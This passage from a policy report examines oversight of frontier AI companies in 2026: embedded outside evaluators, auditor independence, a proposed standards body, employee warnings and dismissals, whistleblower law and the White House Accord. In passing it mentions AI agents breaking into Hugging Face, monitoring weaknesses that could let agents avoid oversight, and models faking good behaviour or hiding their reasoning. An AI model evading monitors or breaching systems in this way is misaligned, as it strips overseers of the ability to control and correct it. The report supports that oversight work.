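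Two of the dismissed researchers were harsher. Mikita Balesni recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why the talks were needed when Altman had promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know more than most of its critics about how it deals with evaluators.

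OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said these assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of an industry standard for this kind of work does not explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's. It does explain why the details took time to settle, and a company has good reason to try out a new arrangement before making it permanent. But OpenAI had a rough standard in Altman's promise, since it knows what its employees can see and whom they can talk to. Anthropic had also given METR something close to employee-level access a month earlier.

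As of November, OpenAI had admitted outside researchers but had not given them employee-like access or promised a date for doing so. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep its word by widening the programme in 2027. For Transluce's follow-on assessment, OpenAI intends to provide access to more models and information on how test results influence releases, which would be a step towards employee-like access.

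### What Anthropic and Google have done

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models remain off limits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic restricts design details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

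METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic initially sought different terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. METR therefore had some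 bargaining power, presumably because Anthropic had made a public promise and needed a credible organisation to help keep it.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

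Anthropic has thus come much closer than OpenAI to what the two chief executives promised, but only one organisation has full access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that the law require embedded evaluators. A legal duty would also bind rivals and be harder for Anthropic's future leaders to abandon.

Google has supported a different form of outside testing. Google DeepMind researchers have described evaluations in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", as quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests run by government bodies. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training a model to pass a particular test and lets evaluators use dangerous or classified questions without sharing them with the developer. But outsiders learn only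 how the model answers, whereas an embedded evaluator could discover whether managers had ignored a warning or skipped a safeguard. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September call to slow down and has put more of his own effort into a proposal for an industry standards body.

### Earlier tests and investigations

Before 2026, outside evaluation mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release to help check claims the developer had chosen to make. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence for them.

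METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 still followed this pattern in most respects. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. Such a report is still informative, but readers cannot tell what the evaluator would have written if it had not needed the company's approval.

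A short test can also end before the developer has finished changing the product. When the British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it found a problem with the safeguards. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that outside testers had confirmed that the fix worked, but it had chosen those testers and reported their results itself. The article's conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word for this slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI did use outside testers.

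In May 2026 METR took a broader approach with a pilot *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies. Comparing companies can show where one developer's oversight of its models is weaker than another's, which no test of a single model can do. METR gathered part of its evidence through a questionnaire, and OpenAI updated some of its answers for the June assessment. A questionnaire gives an outsider some information about practices that no model test would reveal, but the evaluator still has to verify the answers.

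After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They originally had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that researchers lacked good ways to oversee many agents working together.

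The investigation was incomplete, and Mother Jones treats these problems as evidence of that, but more days on site would have solved only part of the problem. Six METR employees at Anthropic also have more records than they can read, so they too will probably need AI agents to search them. If those agents share the weaknesses of the models under investigation, they could miss the same warning signs that the company's monitors miss. Embedded evaluators need good methods for checking their own tools as well as access to the company's.

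Alongside the investigation, METR and Redwood used their three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring as a pilot for longer stays. Their two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and could not take their OpenAI-issued devices off the premises. They found weaknesses that could have allowed agents to avoid oversight. According to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

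Apollo's November terms improve on the publication rights in the July pilot, and the new engagements last longer, so OpenAI can fairly claim progress. But the researchers in the pilot were there to look for flaws in a system that OpenAI was using to control its agents, and they found some. The November agreement with METR leaves the equivalent work for later.

### What makes an evaluator independent

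An evaluator with excellent access can still depend on the company it is examining. Financial auditing has dealt with this problem for much longer than AI has, and the solutions involve settling who pays the auditor, who chooses it, who controls what it may publish, and who ensures that the company acts on its findings.

In the United States, a listed company pays the firm that audits its accounts, which tempts the auditor to please the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after investors learned that its accounts had hidden large debts. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the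 auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

The company has little control over the other two decisions. The annual report includes the auditor's opinion, which the company cannot edit. If the company dismisses its auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements about the accounts. Regulators do not normally accept accounts that the auditor refuses to endorse, so the company has to correct them or risk losing its place on the stock exchange.

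An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the first two decisions matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. For these factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

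Random assignment would be harder with frontier AI because very few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke. Anthropic's first listed condition for an evaluator is the expertise to recognise when a model is faking good behaviour. A central fund and repeat checks need fewer qualified organisations than random assignment. For instance, METR and Apollo could each examine a sample of the other's conclusions.

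Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That is stricter than the rule for financial auditors, who depend on fees from their clients. METR has said that it does not charge AI companies for its evaluations. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the start-up for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined, and he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may still help make models safer, but these ties are a reason not to treat its findings as an audit.

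Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. An evaluator needs access to do its research and keep its reputation, and a company can decide not to invite it back. AI companies choose their own evaluators, which worried experts who spoke to Reuters. The greater danger is that an evaluator will soften a finding or accept a narrow question to keep its access, rather than that it will lie. A rule like the one for dismissed auditors would help. If OpenAI had to announce within days that it had ended an evaluator's access, and the evaluator could publish its own account, it would be harder for OpenAI to drop a critic.

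Anthropic has largely accepted METR's position on publication, and OpenAI has accepted part of it. Neither company has announced a rule requiring it to act on evaluators' findings. The evaluators from the summer pilot, for instance, had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they reported in October. A better contract would require the company to fix a serious flaw by a set date, let the evaluators retest it, and stop the relevant training if the fix failed.

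Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, although Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The examiners are public officials whom the bank did not choose, and their agency can demand records, order the bank to change its practices and penalise it if it refuses. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. It can publish a warning, but managers, directors, customers or politicians must decide whether to respond.

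Even powerful supervisors miss problems. About 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion on complex bets that the bank had not properly reported to the examiners. Regulators then fined the bank and ordered it to improve its controls. Evaluators working inside an AI company are likely to miss problems too, and when they do, the power to impose consequences afterwards matters more than their presence in the company.

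Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched the institute AVERI in January 2026. Its framework for frontier AI auditing describes such arrangements more systematically, using four levels of assurance, as MINT Research notes. At the lowest, auditors examine a system over a limited period. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive them. OpenAI's November agreements resemble the lower levels. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has some of the continuity of the higher levels, but no outside body can enforce it. The White House Accord also provides for external auditors, and if their reports used such a scale, the public would know how much assurance an auditor's approval provides.

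### The proposed standards body

If each company negotiates its own terms, evaluators will have different access at each one, and the company with the weakest terms will face the least scrutiny. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need talented staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI later confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight before they turned to a body of their own.

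Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokers. It writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. It pays for this mostly with fees and fines from the industry. A similar body for AI could set common terms for access and publication and assign evaluators to companies from a shared fund, much as the regulator did in Gujarat. It could also apply the same delay to every member, so a careful company would lose fewer customers to its rivals while it finished testing.

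FINRA's power, however, comes from federal law. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them, and it hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. If FINRA bars a broker for stealing from clients, that person has hardly any brokerages outside the system to move to. An AI company that left a voluntary standards authority could go on training and selling models.

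Government supervision also protects brokers from FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private organisation could put a company out of business on its own authority. Congress would probably have to provide a comparable review if it gave an AI standards authority the power to close a laboratory.

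A purely private body would have trouble with antitrust law as well, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a conspiracy against customers. Regulation does not automatically remove that risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to disconnect their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The exchange operated under a federal statute, but no agency had reviewed the order. Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is legally challenging and would need government support. Shared tests and common publication terms carry less legal risk than an agreement on how fast to train new models.

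Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. A large company can pay for months of testing that a small one cannot afford. The founders could reduce this problem by applying the expensive rules only to the most capable models and giving people from outside the industry a majority of votes on the governing board. Senator Bernie Sanders rejected the approach and called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

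Meta's attitude may matter more in practice. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the members would face a well-funded competitor that could release a model while they waited for approval, which would give them a reason to demand exceptions like those in their own safety frameworks.

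Even without a law, a standards authority could gain some power through insurers and governments. Insurers could refuse to cover companies that failed its inspections, much as the nuclear utilities' insurer requires INPO membership, and governments could buy models only from its members. But neither an insurer nor a customer can order an AI company to stop a training run.

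## Employee concern and the protection of those who speak

Directors, regulators and outside evaluators learn much of what they know about an AI company from its employees. An engineer may see that a team skipped a test, or that a manager dismissed a warning, long before it appears in any report. Employees who are willing to speak therefore make broken commitments more likely to be discovered. In 2026 many AI company employees said publicly that they were worried. Their concerns can serve as oversight only if they reach someone with the power to act and the employees who raise them can bear the consequences.

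### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

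The letter is a request for the means to slow down later. Some of the press reported it as a call to slow down now, including ABC30's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story. The letter did not specify what tools a slowdown would need. They might include methods for checking how much computing power a rival is using for training. Without such methods, no company could trust another's promise to hold back.

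An open letter from AI staff had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that the letter's website listed 1,171 by the next day and that the total soon reached 1,224. The blog also quoted a count of signatories by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

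| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure of 10,219 must refer mainly to DeepMind, because Google's whole workforce is many times larger. The share is therefore too high if some signatories work elsewhere in Google. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

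The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that progress might one day become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. In endorsing the letter, neither company named a condition under which it would slow down, so neither added a commitment that anyone could check.

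### What the signatures show

Employees take little risk by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed. The high share of signers at Anthropic may therefore reflect Amodei's support as well as greater concern among the staff. For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence that employees disagree with their employers.

People signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he thought it was negligent to have no plan for it.

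It is less clear why the other employees did not sign. Some presumably disagreed, while others may never have seen the letter, may have feared for their jobs or may have found the request too weak. LinkedIn's totals also include recruiters and salespeople, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff. The numbers therefore don't show that most employees want a slowdown or that only 4 per cent are worried. They do show that the concern extends to the people who run research at several of the companies.

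A survey that invited everyone in a defined group would be better evidence. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But most of the people invited did not answer, many respondents work at universities, and the survey is now three years old. It shows that such fears were common in the field well before the incidents of 2026, though it does not measure how common they are inside any one company.

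### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His comments drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him days before he resigned. On 10 September, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also criticised the pace of development and called on AI companies to be more open about the risks.

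OpenAI had gone through a similar period in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded employees who had recently left, two of whom had reportedly been dismissed. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence.

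Resignations can have an effect. Four days after Coxon left, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, although the July letter and the break-ins had already put both men under pressure. But a resignation attracts attention only once, and the person who resigns loses access to the evidence. If the most worried employees leave, the company has fewer people who would object to the next decision.

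### From concern to oversight

An employee who stays at the company can report a concern internally, which is the quickest route and lets the company fix a problem without revealing secrets. Internal reporting fails when the manager who receives the report would have to delay a product because of it, or when the report never gets past that manager. It also fails when staff misjudge a warning sign, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

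Employees who refuse to work on a project have much more influence as a group than alone, because a manager can give one person's task to someone else. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. Employees can win a commitment by withholding their work, but the commitment lasts only as long as they are willing to do so again. Refusal is particularly risky for foreign staff on the common H-1B visa, who generally have up to 60 days to find a new employer if they lose their job.

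A regulator can investigate an employee's concern if it has authority over the matter. Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, and need not state the reason. Whistleblower laws limit this, but they mainly protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. An employee who reports concerns about a dangerous but legal training run may have no protection.

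Publishing the information puts the employee at the greatest legal risk. Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can sue a former employee for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect people who give the secret to a journalist.

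Financial pressure can stop employees from using any of these routes. They receive much of their pay as shares, which can be worth far more than their salaries. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his right to speak because of this publicity, since the law offered him little help.

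### The "Right to Warn" letter and its demands

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks from activities that were still legal. They asked the companies for four promises.

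The letter's first demand was that companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not punish critics by taking their shares. OpenAI had conceded most of this shortly before the letter appeared. Anthropic also said in its 2025 safety policy that it would not use such clauses to keep people from raising safety concerns in public.

They also wanted an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for some employees and pass the reports to their directors every quarter, but it does not require them to connect staff with independent experts.

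The third promise was to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. OpenAI says it has such a culture, and three of its former safety researchers say that culture is in danger.

The fourth demand is that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. It is the furthest of the demands from being met in the United States. Companies understandably object that an employee could wrongly decide the internal process had failed and reveal a design that rivals could copy. But without some last resort, a company can ignore a report and rely on confidentiality to keep it quiet.

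### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment at the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

All three had argued for preserving the ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. Investigators used these records to work out what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but its developer would find it harder to notice a plan to misbehave. Over the summer, Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him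 to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

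OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

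The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they and Greenblatt deny being the source of the leak. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.

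By contrast, OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to the researchers' letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had unsuccessfully asked the IT department to remove it, and then opened a sensitive message by accident, which she reported within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

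Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and people who raise safety concerns can also break rules. But only the company has the results of its investigation, and the deleted messages could have helped either side. Earlier cases are just as hard to judge. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation,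 and that the remaining staff notice this.

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They asked OpenAI to embed outside evaluators as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep letting its researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations. The committee could have examined whether the dismissals were fair, since it does not report to the managers who made them.

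Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or speak to third parties. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured this fear independently. The fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are obeying it.

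*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Altman had no legal duty to comply.

### Were the rules clear?

OpenAI calls its policies "clear". The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along. Both claims could be partly true if OpenAI had a clear general ban on sharing model designs but no clear rule about which app an employee should use to arrange a meeting with METR. If OpenAI published the policies in force that summer, readers could judge how much guidance staff had.

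Greenblatt had three roles that could easily blur. He was an outside campaigner for limits on opaque models, Balesni says he had permission to discuss that subject with Greenblatt, and Greenblatt was also a contractor helping METR read OpenAI's records. A message appropriate to one role might have been a breach in another. People inside OpenAI also disagreed about METR's access. Mia Glaese, the company's vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would see too little.

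A workable rule would state in writing which subjects are off limits and which channels to use, and would let staff discuss everything else. It would also require a record of the conversations, which an employee accused of leaking could use as evidence. Anthropic's October arrangement with METR comes close by naming the excluded categories, while OpenAI's November terms rely on lists of approved people. Such lists are easy to follow but exclude any employee managers would rather not put forward.

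### What the law protects

Two laws and a pending American bill deal directly with people who report dangers from AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The EU's AI Act extended the general EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | Who | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
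|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | A lawsuit, temporary court orders, and legal fees if the employee wins |
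| EU directive (in force for the AI Act) | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Set by each country, but must include interim relief and full compensation |
| Federal bill (pending) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

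SB 53 addresses part of the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter by letting employees report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The weakness of California's AI law is that its whistleblower protections cover few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a contractor probably does not, nor does a software engineer who discovers that monitoring records were deleted. California's general whistleblower law covers the engineer, but only for reports of illegal conduct. The danger must also be very large, since the AI law defines a catastrophic risk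 as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale, so an employee who had reported it would have had to argue that it revealed a much greater danger.

The EU directive covers many more people and comes closest to the fourth demand of 2024. A worker may go public if the authorities have not acted in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The employer has to prove that any later punishment had another cause. But the directive protects reports of legal breaches, not of risks in general, and it works through the national laws of EU countries. It would help an employee in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

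None of the three includes outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report. Under SB 53, the three dismissed researchers would probably count as covered employees, but their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would not be protected disclosures. Their warnings to managers about losing the ability to monitor models might be protected, if they had reasonable cause to believe this created a catastrophic risk. They would then have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to approved evaluators.

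Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report that their company has misled investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Since Anthropic listed in November, the law could protect an employee there who reported that the company had lied to shareholders about its safety tests, and the reward might make up for lost shares. The law would not help an employee whose company had described a serious danger accurately.

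The federal bill would cover contractors and former staff nationwide, and it would protect people who report that a company has not responded properly to a specific danger. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Grassley will no longer chair the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so it could survive the change. The new majority will also be able to subpoena OpenAI's records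 of the three dismissals, which the 20 House Democrats could not do in October.

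## Agreements between AI companies and governments

As of early December 2026, the leading AI companies and the US government have no clear deal on safety. The companies have signed a short accord with President Trump, they let government scientists test some models before release, and they sell models to federal agencies. Only the sales contracts are legally binding, and they cover how the government may use a model rather than how a company develops it.

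A clear deal would name its parties and set out what each owes the other, who checks compliance, what happens if a party fails to comply, how long the deal lasts and how a party can leave. Unlike a promise, a deal gives each side something in return. Suppose the government guaranteed five years of uniform national rules, and the companies agreed not to release a new model until a named agency had tested it. Each side would have a reason to comply even without goodwill, because a company that skipped the test would lose the guarantee and a government that changed the rules early would lose its access to the models.

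California and the EU have obtained firmer commitments from AI companies than any the White House has. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California has named parties and a court to settle disputes, and neither side can leave it without the other's consent. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with a law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Nearly two dozen technology executives attended the White House lunch that produced the Accord (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in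 shift toward stronger safety measures*), but only six companies signed it. Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges, did not sign.

The text fits on a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
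2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The layers are meant to catch each other's failures. If an agent left its test environment and nobody acted on the alert, the internal team should discover the lapse. If the team missed it, the auditor might notice that such alerts often went unanswered, and the committee could then make managers change the procedure. OpenAI's staff advised letting the test behind the Hugging Face attack continue, a judgement that second and third reviewers could have corrected.

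| Element of a clear deal | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| Named parties | Trump and six companies |
| Duties on each side | Four layers of control for the companies, nothing for the government |
| Verification | An outside auditor or evaluator that each company chooses for itself |
| Consequences | None |
| Term | None, and no deadlines in the original text |
| Way out | No procedure, so a company can simply stop |

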